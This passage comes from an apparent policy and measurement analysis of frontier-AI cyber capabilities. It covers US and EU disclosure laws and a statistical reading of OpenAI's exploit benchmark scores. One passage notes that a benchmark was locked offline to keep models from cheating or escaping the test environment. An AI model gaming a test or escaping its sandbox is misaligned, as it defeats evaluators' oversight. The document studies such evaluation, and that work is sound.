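Any duty to publish those comes from the general-purpose AI code of practice. Its chairs call it "a voluntary tool" for complying with the Act, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time they put it on the market, with a short delay allowed in some cases. They must update the report if later evidence materially undermines their case that the risk is acceptable.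 Every signatory must assess the risk of cyber offence. This includes the risk of a model helping people carry out large attacks, which California's definition appears to leave out.

Signatories publish a summary of this report only if, and to the extent that, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and safeguards. Signatories need not publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as a model they have already assessed.

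The Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Among other things, it can demand information, get access to a model and recall it, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that has not signed the code can show compliance with the Act by other means, so it has no duty under the code to publish a summary.

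| Law | Duty to test | What an authority receives | What the public receives | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Through the developer's own framework | Summaries of risk from internal use | Framework; summaries of assessments and results at release | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Through the developer's own framework | As in California, plus registration | As in California; the state may add to it | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
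| Illinois, SB 315 | Through the developer's own framework, from 2028 | As in California, plus registration and a redacted audit report | As in California, in machine-readable form, plus a redacted audit report | 2027, with framework and audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, with the voluntary code | Direct | Evaluation results and a full report on the model | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risk | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

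### What developers may redact

The three American laws have nearly identical redaction rules. A developer may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with another law. It must describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years.

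For example, a developer could remove the name of a program in which its model found unpatched flaws and explain that publishing the name would endanger the program's users. That is a public-safety reason, because the "cybersecurity" ground covers only the developer's own systems. The developer would find it harder to argue that a percentage on a known benchmark endangers anyone, although it might claim that the score reveals a trade secret.

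California and New York don't require developers to give regulators the full text they keep. In Illinois, the auditor can read the full text, but officials who ask for the audit report get a copy that may be redacted.

A developer may also be able to avoid the redaction rules by writing a shorter summary. The duty to explain applies when a developer "redacts information in a document", but if an internal assessment contains 30 scores and the published summary mentions none, the developer may never have redacted anything. None of the three laws specifies whether leaving a result out of a summary counts as a redaction. If it did, every summary would be a redaction, which can't be what lawmakers meant. But if it doesn't, a developer can withhold a score without giving a reason, as long as it never puts the score in the document.

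Under the EU code, the regulator, the AI Office, receives more information than the public. Signatories may cut anything from the public summary that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not publicly justify each cut. The AI Office receives the report without those cuts, unless national security law requires them. Signatories also keep detailed records of their evaluations for at least ten years.

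### A developer that wants to publish only its decision

Suppose a large frontier developer finds that its new model solves 45% of an exploit benchmark, up from 15% for its previous model. The developer concludes that the new model is still below its cyber threshold and wants to publish only that conclusion.

In California, the decision alone would not be enough if the tests formed part of a catastrophic-risk assessment under the framework. The developer would also have to summarize the assessment, state how far outsiders took part and describe the other steps it took. It could probably leave out both percentages. SB 53 does not define "results", so the word could mean the scores or the developer's conclusion from them. Even if it means the scores, the developer could summarize them by saying that exploit-writing had improved substantially, without giving a figure.

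It is less clear whether the developer could hide the rise altogether. SB 53 prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, so claiming that cyber capability had hardly changed would be legally risky. If the developer said only that the score was "below the threshold", a court might find this misleading because the developer knew that the score had tripled, or it might find that the statement was true and that the developer did not have to report the trend. SB 53 also protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The developer could argue that the benchmark measures help to human attackers and so falls outside the legal definition of catastrophic risk, but this argument would be weak if its own framework treats exploit scores as evidence about autonomous attacks.

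If the developer kept the model for internal use, it would not have to publish a report on the model. It would send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

In New York, the answers would be the same from January 2027, unless the state's new office adds a requirement. In Illinois, the developer would have to provide its summaries in machine-readable form, and from 2028 an auditor could ask to see the scores. But the auditor might learn of the rise many months after release, and would only have to report on whether the developer complied.

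In the EU, a signatory would have to give the AI Office its evaluation results, including the tripled exploit score. Publishing only the decision would probably fall short of the "high-level" description the code requires in a public summary, but the developer could leave out the percentages. The developer might instead claim that no public summary was necessary. The code does not make clear how outsiders could contest that claim without having seen the results. The exemption for models at least as safe as an earlier one would be difficult to use because the exploit score has tripled.

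### Voluntary promises and enforcement

Before these laws, publication was voluntary. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, including tests of dangerous capabilities where disclosure was responsible. The companies faced no penalty for breaking this promise, and each decided for itself what was responsible to disclose. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that "not all developers" were reporting consistently and sufficiently.

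The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing one for GPT-4.1 would be judged differently under SB 53. The law has no exception for "experimental" releases, only for access given primarily to develop or evaluate a model, which is a poor description of a product that people use for their own work. A developer also can't avoid the law by declaring that a model is not a frontier model, because the legal test is now the amount of computing used to train it, though outsiders often don't know that figure. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether others can verify who is covered.

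SB 53 also makes some promises enforceable. If a large developer's framework commits it to publishing benchmark scores, leaving them out could bring a penalty. But the developer can delete the commitment if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require most of the numbers in the system cards of late 2026, so developers could legally stop publishing them.

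By late 2026, New York was still preparing to enforce its act. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal is open and that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) adds that a new centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' frameworks. If the centre tests released models itself, New York could compare the results with the developers' summaries.

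The American penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A large frontier developer has revenue above $500 million by definition, so the $1 million maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2% of its revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's 3% maximum would be $600 million. Federal rules may also override the state laws, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

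## What does a jump on one benchmark show?

OpenAI's December 10 statement, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), reports that CTF scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, in November. OpenAI expected its next models to "continue on this trajectory". Another rise of 49 points would take the score to an impossible 125%, so the forecast has to be about the ability behind the score. How much the two percentages show about that ability depends on how OpenAI obtained them.

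### From 27% to 76%

The higher figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). The tasks were publicly available CTF challenges that an in-house expert had judged to need professional-level skill. Each required at least two linked exploitation steps and more than copying a textbook example. The challenges covered web applications, cryptography, attacks on running programs and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). The model had a Linux computer with common hacking tools installed and could run commands much as a person would.

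OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one complete attempt. It does not explain how it chose the 12. A model that succeeded only once in 16 attempts would get credit 75% of the time if OpenAI drew the 12 at random, and every time if it chose them to include the success. Either way, the published score is far above the success rate of a single attempt. If all the challenges were equally hard, a pass@12 of 76% would mean that about 11% of single attempts succeeded, and a pass@12 of 27% would mean about 2.6%. Real challenges vary in difficulty, so these are not estimates for either model, but a model could score 76% and still fail most of its attempts.

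The lower figure dates from the launch of GPT-5, the subject of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had rebuilt its challenge set in July, and the later changes it lists concern other tests, so the two models probably faced the same challenges. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained to continue a task after filling its context window, the text it can consider at one time. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows and named its ability to handle long tasks as a main cause of the improvement. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives the same explanation and adds that longer autonomous work makes brute-force attacks possible. The gain is real, since an attacker would benefit from this persistence too, but it is weaker evidence that the newer model understood exploitation better.

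Other results in the November card partly support the jump. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed four simulated-network scenarios that GPT-5 had failed. But it did no better in Irregular's tests, solving 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1. Irregular had little time to experiment with the multiple-window feature, so it may have underestimated the model. If so, the two sets of results are consistent, because most of the CTF gain would have come from long-running work that Irregular could not fully test.

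The choice of starting point also makes the rise look steeper. The security company XBOW (2025) pointed out that in OpenAI's CTF tests, GPT-5 had scored slightly below o3, whose card OpenAI published in April. Someone measuring from o3 would see no progress for four months, and then see the score nearly triple in three months. Two scores are not enough to tell whether such a rise is part of a steady trend or a single large step.

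OpenAI responded to the jump by planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level, although its Safety Advisory Group had just found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not. OpenAI considered excellent results on its CTF, web-application and cyber-range tests necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the designers of CTF tasks lay out the attack paths in advance. This was a sensible use of weak evidence. A jump can justify preparations even if it can't justify a classification, because preparing too late leaves a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, while preparing too early wastes some money and effort.

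By OpenAI's own judgement, the forecast soon came true. On February 5, 2026, eight weeks after the statement, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. A month later, it applied High-level cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). But the February rating does little to confirm that CTF scores predict dangerous ability, because OpenAI assigned it as a precaution and was judging its own forecast. By September, OpenAI had retired its CTF set because recent models had saturated it.

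### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on four tests

The step from GPT-5.6 Sol in July to GPT-6 Astra in September is easier to judge because both models took several tests. In two of them, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the model has to exploit a known flaw. ExploitGym contains 502 flaws in ordinary C and C++ programs, 181 in the V8 browser engine and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each flaw, the model also receives an input that triggers it. The model gets credit only for unauthorized code execution. *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, justifies this rule by noting that an attacker who achieves such execution has full control of the system and can steal its secrets.

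In Sandbox Bench, the model has to find the flaw as well as exploit it. OpenAI modelled the 22 targets on software in its own internal systems. They are 5 runtimes (which execute other programs), 14 file parsers and 3 egress proxies (which control outgoing network traffic).

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the targets in its benchmark of the same name as real systems, such as mobile devices, databases and hosted services, with the defences they have in practice. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look. The model receives an objective that the testers can verify, and may reach it through a new or known vulnerability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra and Sol on the same snapshot of the benchmark, so a change in the tasks can't explain the difference in their results.

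The table gives the scores and their rise in percentage points and in odds. The odds are the number of successes for each failure, or p/(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks solved.

| Test | Tasks | Credit | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in points | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws | Partial, pooled over five attempts | 78.5% | 100% | 21.5 | Undefined |
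| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws | All or nothing | 30.3% | 42.4% | 12.1 | 1.7-fold |
| FrontierCyber | 226 objectives on real systems | All or nothing | 34 (15.0%) | 86 (38.1%) | 23.0 | 3.5-fold |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets, nearly all with zero-days | All or nothing | 1 (4.5%) | 10 (45.5%) | 40.9 | 17.5-fold |

On Sandbox Bench, for example, Sol had 1 success and 21 failures, so its odds were 1/21, or 0.048. Astra's odds were 10/12, or 0.83, 17.5 times as high. On FrontierCyber, the odds rose from 34/192 to 86/140, and on ExploitGym they rose from 0.303/0.697 to 0.424/0.576.

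Odds are useful because a gain of one percentage point means more at some scores than at others. A model that goes from 1% to 2% has doubled its successes, and one that goes from 98% to 99% has halved its failures. Both have roughly doubled their odds, while a model that goes from 50% to 51% has raised its odds by only 4%.

The formula divides by zero at 100%, so Astra's perfect ExploitBench score shows that it reached the top of the test but not how far its ability extends beyond it. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, so letting it think for longer could not have raised its score. Scores can still improve on the newer set of 20 flaws that OpenAI built to reduce the risk of memorization. Astra scored 39.0% on that set and Sol 5.5%, an 11-fold rise in odds. But OpenAI blames Sol's low score on a limit of 300 turns, or steps, per attempt. Under looser limits,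 Sol scored 11.5%, which reduces the rise to about 5-fold.

None of these ratios measures how much better Astra is at hacking in general. A benchmark produces a large jump if many of its tasks lie just beyond the older model's ability, and a small one if most are easy for both models or too hard for both. On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in two JavaScript engines, OpenAI reports a rise from 79.1% to 85.4%, a 1.5-fold increase in odds. A developer could have led with Sandbox Bench to alarm readers or SEC-bench Pro to reassure them, and reported an accurate score either way.

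### How much of a jump could be chance

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its designers could have chosen, and a different selection would have produced a different score. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying success rate. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times with new tasks of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals calculated in this way would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval, which OpenAI uses for some other tests in the Astra card, suits small samples:

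[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96. On Sandbox Bench, the interval is about 27% to 65% for Astra, which scored 10 out of 22, and about 1% to 22% for Sol, which scored 1 out of 22. The intervals are narrower on the larger tests. On FrontierCyber, they are 32% to 45% for Astra and 11% to 20% for Sol. On ExploitGym, they are 39% to 46% for Astra and 27% to 33% for Sol.

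The 17.5-fold rise in odds on Sandbox Bench is very uncertain. If Sol had solved one more target, the rise would have been 8.3-fold. A standard approximation, which treats the two models' results as separate samples, gives a 95% interval of roughly 2-fold to 150-fold. The same method gives 2.2-fold to 5.5-fold for FrontierCyber and 1.4-fold to 2.1-fold for ExploitGym. The Sandbox Bench interval contains the whole FrontierCyber interval, so the data do not show that Astra improved more on one benchmark than on the other.

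The improvement itself is hard to explain as luck. If the two models were equally able, each target that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. Sol solved one target. If Astra solved it too, then Astra alone solved 9 targets and Sol alone solved none. If not, the split was 10 to 1. Equally able models would produce a split this lopsided about 1% of the time or less.

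These calculations count each task as a separate piece of evidence, which overstates how much evidence there is. A technique that works against one file parser may work against several others, and a gap in the model's knowledge may make it fail on all of them. For example, SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test that OpenAI added to the Astra card, has 262 tasks, but its designers derived them from only 19 programs by varying the programming language, the compiler settings and the protection against analysis. A model that can reverse-engineer one of the programs is more likely to solve all of its variants.

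Statisticians can use the formula n/(1 + (m − 1)r) to estimate how many unrelated tasks would provide as much information as n related ones. Here m is the typical number of tasks in a group, and r is how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 to 1. The 22 targets in Sandbox Bench form three groups, with an average of about seven targets each. OpenAI doesn't publish r. If r were 0.2, the 22 targets would provide about as much information as 10 unrelated ones, and the interval for Astra would widen to 20–73%.

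More tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval, but they would not make the test more representative. OpenAI chose software like its own because it wanted to know which parts to strengthen first. Even a perfectly precise score on such software could be a poor predictor of performance on hospital networks or mobile phones.

### Cost, reliability and the hardest tasks

Two models with the same score can differ greatly in cost per success. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is about the Zero Energy range, where both models succeeded in every completed attempt. Mathur reports that the median cost per success was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a drop of about 60%.

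Irregular also estimated that a successful solution cost roughly a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming both models had the same price per token. If Astra's tokens cost twice as much as Sol's, the saving would shrink from two-thirds to one-third. For ExploitGym, OpenAI plots success against the number of output tokens and finds that Astra's advantage is especially clear for shorter solutions. The difference between the models may therefore be larger than the 12.1 points in the table for an attacker on a small budget.

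The apparent size of a jump between two models on the same tasks can depend heavily on how many attempts they get. On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and Sol solved 55.9%, so Astra's odds of solving a task were about 6 times Sol's. Within four attempts, they solved 99.2% and 68.7%, and Astra's odds were more than 50 times Sol's. Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol for those four attempts.

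A score for solving a task at least once can also hide a gain in reliability. In Irregular's long attack scenarios, the number that the model solved at least once rose by half, from six to nine out of ten, while its average success rate more than doubled, from 27% to 59%. The gain in average success rate would matter more to a criminal who wanted to run the same operation against many victims.

FrontierCyber's overall result also combines 86 challenges of very different difficulty. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. The odds of solving a challenge rose about 10-fold on Easy, 2.4-fold on Medium and 3.1-fold on Hard, so the overall figure of 3.5 doesn't describe each tier well. The tiers reflect Irregular's predictions of difficulty, which were not entirely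 right, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

A count of solved tasks also gives equal credit to successes with very different consequences. While attempting FrontierCyber challenges, Astra found a flaw in a widely used open-source database that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It affected several release lines, including the latest. Astra also found that an app with permission to read text messages on an up-to-date phone could also change or delete them. Both are security failures, but the database flaw could expose far more people's data.

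Some abilities barely changed. Irregular's set of smaller exercises includes some on evasion, or avoiding detection, where Sol had an average success rate of 51% and Astra 52%. Sol already succeeded in 94% of the simulated network attacks and 85% of the vulnerability exercises, and Astra reached 100% in both. An intruder in a well-monitored network needs evasion as well as exploits, so better exploit-writing alone might not make a complete operation much more likely to succeed.

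### Did Astra defeat hardened targets?

The results of OpenAI's expert-led searches and Irregular's tests appear to conflict on the best-protected systems. In OpenAI's searches, Astra defeated the official release of a hardened browser after 41 hours in total and a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. Irregular reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI and Irregular tested Astra under different conditions. OpenAI ran it at the Ultra reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents, while Irregular's test environments had no access to the public internet. Because Irregular turned off the content sandbox in its browser test, its result doesn't show whether Astra could have escaped the sandbox. Astra's exploit there ran code only inside the affected process, and a complete attack on an ordinary browser would also have needed a sandbox escape. OpenAI's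 browser search required such an escape, and Astra found one.

Chance could also account for some of the difference. With zero successes on seven Elite challenges, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0% to about 35%. If Astra could solve a quarter of all such challenges, it would still fail all seven about 13% of the time. Irregular does not say whether "fully hardened" and "Elite" mean the same thing, but if they overlap heavily, its result is much stronger evidence against frequent success than against occasional success.

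OpenAI's result has the opposite weakness. Two working attacks prove that Astra can succeed, but OpenAI does not report how many searches failed. It describes the targets as "including a browser and an operating-system kernel", which leaves open whether there were others. The two reports are therefore compatible. Astra sometimes defeats hardened software when it has a lot of time and computing power, but it did not do so in Irregular's tests. The reports would conflict only if both teams had given Astra the same target, protections and budget.

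The distinction matters less for many organizations than for the Critical threshold, because most of their systems are not fully hardened. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, even though Astra failed on the hardest targets.

### The ExploitGym scores after Astra

The score rose from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber to 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber in November, a 2-fold increase in odds, which is slightly more than the 1.7-fold increase from Sol to Astra. Specialization also seems to have helped more in the newer generation. GPT-6 Cyber scored 6.1 points higher than Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Cyber's 1.8-point lead over Sol.

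Some of those 6.1 points may reflect fewer refusals. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra had attempted without refusing, which implies that Astra refused others. OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitGym without production safeguards, but this does not necessarily remove refusals that the model learned in training. Help Net Security also reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. This count can't be compared with a benchmark score without the number of failures.

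The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* gives earlier ExploitGym scores of 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. If they were comparable with the later scores, GPT-5.5-Cyber would have beaten GPT-5.6 Cyber by more than seven points. It is more likely that the test or its settings changed than that OpenAI released a weaker successor, so the earlier scores should not go in the same series as the later ones.

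OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, separates the cyber tests that informed its Critical decision from those it ran only for information. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are its most capable released models for cybersecurity. The statement doesn't include how much more capable they are than GPT-6 Astra, so it can't be used to extend the ExploitGym series.

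Two scores are a poor basis for a growth rate, even if they come from the same test. Sol and Astra came out about two months apart, and the ExploitGym score rose by 12.1 points. At that pace, the score would reach 100% by the middle of 2027. If the odds instead kept rising 1.7-fold every two months, it would be about 90% by then. The two scores can't show which forecast is better, or whether either is any good, because the interval between them depends on when OpenAI chose to release its models.

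The ExploitGym results do support the narrower conclusion that the best models have become substantially better at turning a known flaw into a working attack, and that Astra does it with fewer tokens than Sol. Software users should therefore expect the first attacks sooner after a flaw is disclosed, which is a good reason to install security updates faster. They can't use the scores to calculate their risk of a break-in, because ExploitGym has no defenders who might notice the attack, and the public version of Astra refuses to write exploits.

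## When can scores from two cards be compared?

Published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench range from 5.8% to 68.7% on the same 262 challenges. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark to measure reverse engineering, report the whole range in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. Each challenge is a binary, a program compiled into the form a computer runs, and the model must complete all six tasks to solve it. Some binaries are games with hidden features, and others are harmless imitations of malware, which the model must clean up without damaging the user's files.

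| Setting | Reasoning effort | Limits per run | Cyber safeguards | Attempts | Solved by Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Highest | 500 steps, 6 hours | On | One | 31.5% of graded runs |
| Internal | Medium | None | Off | One | 5.8% |
| Internal | High | None | Off | One | 16.7% |
| Internal | XHigh | None | Off | One | 41.2% |
| Internal | Max | None | Off | One | 55.8% |
| Internal | Max | None | Off | Four | 68.7% |

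Comparing two scores isolates the difference between two models only if the test conditions match. The conditions are the version of the tasks, the grader, the number of attempts, the tools, the token or time budget, the exact version of the model and the safeguards.

The budget matters most in this table. At Max, Sol wrote an average of 241,500 output tokens per attempt, more than eight times as many as at Medium, and solved almost ten times as many binaries. Astra's score depends much less on effort. It solved 72.2% in a single attempt at Medium and 88.0% at Max, so its lead over Sol falls from 66 points to 32. The 66-point lead is more relevant to an attacker with little money, and the 32-point lead to one who can pay for long runs. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported only each model's best score at any effort, so its tables show the smaller lead.

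Tools and prompts differ between companies. In the internal runs, OpenAI's models worked through Codex and Anthropic's through Claude Code, the programs each company's models use to run commands. The wording of the task also affected scores. When the testers added one sentence explaining how the grader judges malware clean-up, Opus 5.5's single-attempt score rose from 76.3% to 82.1%, while Mythos 5.1's rose only from 53.3% to 53.9%. Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 is 11.7 points with the original prompt and 5.9 with the clarified one.

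Conditions can also differ within a single table. In its launch announcement, OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 12.5% on SRE-Bench, beside 88.0% for Astra and 55.9% for Sol. The 12.5% almost certainly comes from the public setting, because Spence and colleagues report the same figure for Opus 5 in that setting. Sol scored 31.5% in the public setting, so its lead over Opus 5 shrinks from 43 points to 19 when the conditions match.

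OpenAI took more care with ExploitGym. For Fable 5.1, it used the score of the less restricted Mythos 5.1, so that refusals would not lower the result. It also disclosed that it had lifted the benchmark's six-hour limit for Astra and Sol. The disclosure covers only those two models, but OpenAI says both work fast enough that the limit makes little difference.

### Single and repeated attempts

Astra leads Sol on SRE-Bench by 32.1 points with one attempt and by 30.5 points with four attempts, where Astra solved 99.2% and Sol solved 68.7%. The two leads are almost equal because both models get the same number of attempts in each comparison. Mistakenly comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would increase the lead to 43.3 points, while comparing Astra's single-attempt score with Sol's four-attempt score would reduce it to 19.3 points.

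The gap in points is similar for one attempt and for four, but the ratio of Sol's failures to Astra's is much larger with four. In a single attempt, Sol failed 3.7 times as often as Astra. After four attempts, Sol had 82 unsolved binaries and Astra had two.

Readers can't use the formula for independent attempts to convert between single-attempt and four-attempt scores. If Sol had the same 55.9% chance on every binary, it would solve 96% of them within four attempts. It solved far fewer because its success rate varies widely between binaries, and extra attempts add little when a model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. In the internal runs at Max, Sol solved at least 87% of the file-format and network-protocol binaries in a single attempt, whatever programming language they were written in. On games written in Rust, it succeeded in 1.6% of attempts.

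A developer can solve the conversion problem by publishing the number of successes per task. If a model succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, the chance that k of those attempts, drawn at random, include a success is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Spence and colleagues report that Astra solved 191 binaries in all four attempts, 33 in three, 23 in two, 13 in one and 2 in none. For two attempts, the formula gives full credit for the first two groups, five-sixths for the third and one-half for the fourth. Astra's pass@2 is therefore 95.3%, a figure that anyone could compare with another developer's pass@2. The method can't go beyond the number of attempts that the developer made, so four attempts cannot yield a pass@12.

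To benefit from a high score for repeated attempts, a user must also be able to recognize the successful attempt. Astra failed to complete all six tasks in 126 of its 1,048 attempts, and the private grader identified the successes afterwards. A person with an exploit can usually run it to see whether it works, but someone who asks what an unfamiliar program does may not notice a wrong answer.

### Runs that end without a score

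Of Astra's 262 public runs on SRE-Bench, 81 produced nothing to grade, mostly because the model refused. Spence and colleagues exclude such runs and report that Astra solved 149 of 181, or 82.3%. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a public results page for the same benchmark, scores every unfinished binary as zero. Under that rule, Astra would score 56.9%.

For its biology tests, OpenAI also calculates a third figure that counts refusals as successes, to get a cautious upper bound on ability. On one set of 60 questions about laboratory work, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. On SRE-Bench, counting all 81 ungraded runs as successes would give 87.8%.

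Even Sol's average on the six firmware binaries differs between the paper (6.00 out of 6) and the results page (5.00). This is probably because five runs earned full marks and the sixth produced no result, which the paper excluded from the average and the results page counted as zero.

Leaving runs out can also change which kinds of tasks a score covers. None of Astra's runs on games or firmware were graded, so its 82.3% covers only network protocols, file formats and malware. Sol's 31.5% includes games, and Vals AI reports that Sol fully solved none of them. On the 192 binaries in Astra's three remaining domains, the percentages on the results page imply that Sol solved 75, or 39%. Astra solved 149 of the same 192, or 78%, if its ungraded runs count as failures. On this comparison, Astra's lead is 39 points instead of 51.

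How to count refusals depends on the question. A company deciding whether Astra can help its malware analysts should count them as failures, because a refusal gives an analyst no help. Someone estimating what the model could do once an attacker has bypassed its safeguards should exclude refusals or, better, use a result from a test with the safeguards off.

### When the test changes between cards

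OpenAI changed its method for ExploitBench between the GPT-5.6 card in July and the Astra card in September. It revised the metric to match the benchmark's public leaderboard and updated the systems it runs the test on. It reports that scores rose slightly overall. A reader who compared Sol's score from the July card with Astra's from the September card would therefore credit Astra with some of the revision's effect.

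The choice of metric can change a score even if the model's output stays the same. Suppose a model shows eight of ExploitBench's 16 capabilities in one attempt and two different ones in another. It scores 62.5% if the developer pools the attempts, as OpenAI now does, and 50% if only the best attempt counts. Some published ExploitBench results give no partial credit. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 of 41 flaws, or 51%, but this figure can't be compared with Sol's 78.5%, which includes credit for unfinished exploits.

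The grader for SEC-bench Pro changed between cards. The benchmark requires models to find 183 flaws and submit an input that triggers each one. For the July card, OpenAI used the public grader, which runs each input on the vulnerable, patched and current versions of the software and checks whether the fault lies in the intended source files. OpenAI found that this last check was too inaccurate, which capped scores. If a grader wrongly rejects one in ten correct answers, even a perfect model scores only 90%, and two strong models may look equally good because both have reached the cap.

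For the September card, a second AI agent reviewed each model's work and checked whether repairing the intended files would stop the input from working. This should let correct answers through, but the agent can make its own mistakes, and OpenAI does not report how often it agrees with human graders. OpenAI also kept using the May 2026 version of the tasks. This kept the tasks consistent across the series, but the test is narrower than the newer version, which includes Linux.

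OpenAI moved to "v1" of ExploitGym, which prevents the model from installing software packages during a run and keeps it offline throughout. The change was meant to make it harder for a model to cheat or escape the test environment. A model that doesn't cheat may still score lower because it can't download a useful tool, and a model that had been finding answers online will score lower. This may help explain why GPT-5.5-Cyber's earlier score of 39.5% is higher than the 32.1% scored by its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

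Test designers also change tasks to remove shortcuts. An early build of one SRE-Bench game contained the internal name of a hidden feature as readable text, and an AI agent found the feature by searching for it. Spence and colleagues removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks. A score from before that fix would partly measure the ability to search text.

The model can change too. OpenAI warns that the Astra card's figures for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. Revised figures can also be confusing. On September 1, OpenAI reported that Sol strayed from its target 56% of the time on the decoy-target test, which measures behavior rather than skill. Two days later, it reported 48% for what appears to be the same test, without explaining the difference.

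### Repairing a series

In most of these cases, a developer can make the scores comparable by rescoring the older model under the new conditions. If only the metric or the grader has changed, the developer can regrade the saved answers. Changes to offline rules, tasks or time limits affect what the model does during the test, so the developer has to run the model again. Either way, readers should compare the two scores in the newer card and ignore the figure in the older one. OpenAI similarly warns against comparing its general safety benchmark scores directly with those in earlier cards.

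Running a model again can be expensive. Spence and colleagues estimate that Sol's 4,192 internal runs, at four levels of effort, cost about $162,000 at published rates, or $39 per run. A single attempt at each binary would cost about $10,000 at that average. OpenAI can afford this for the previous model, but rerunning five or six earlier models to build a longer series would be a substantial project. The developer also needs to have kept the original versions, since rerunning an updated version measures a different model.

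Once models saturate a test, rerunning tests can't fully restore comparisons between older and newer models. OpenAI used its internal CTF set and CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, to judge whether models reached the High level, but retired both because recent models had saturated them. Astra has no published score on either, so the CTF series that rose from 27% to 76% in late 2025 can't be extended to it. OpenAI could run older models on the new tests, but many would score close to zero, which would make them as hard to rank as newer models that score close to 100% on the old tests.

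If a developer runs a few models on both the old and new tests before retiring the old one, readers can see roughly which score on the new test corresponds to the top of the old one. Percentages from the two tests still aren't on the same scale, because the tests measure different skills. For example, a model could be excellent at CTF tasks and poor at browser exploits.

Whether a test is saturated can depend on the setting. With four attempts at Max effort, Astra leaves only two SRE-Bench binaries unsolved, so only those two could distinguish it from a better model. With one attempt at Low effort, it solves 52.3%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Developers could therefore keep a test useful for longer by also reporting results from settings with less effort and fewer attempts. This wouldn't work for ExploitBench, because Astra's score is already perfect at Low effort.

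### Skill and memory

In one ExploitBench run, Astra received the description and patch of a known browser flaw but failed to turn it into a working exploit. According to OpenAI, Astra then recalled a different known flaw and used it to run its own code on the target. The test used an old version of the software, so the target must have contained both flaws. OpenAI acknowledged that prior knowledge of flaws may have inflated the scores.

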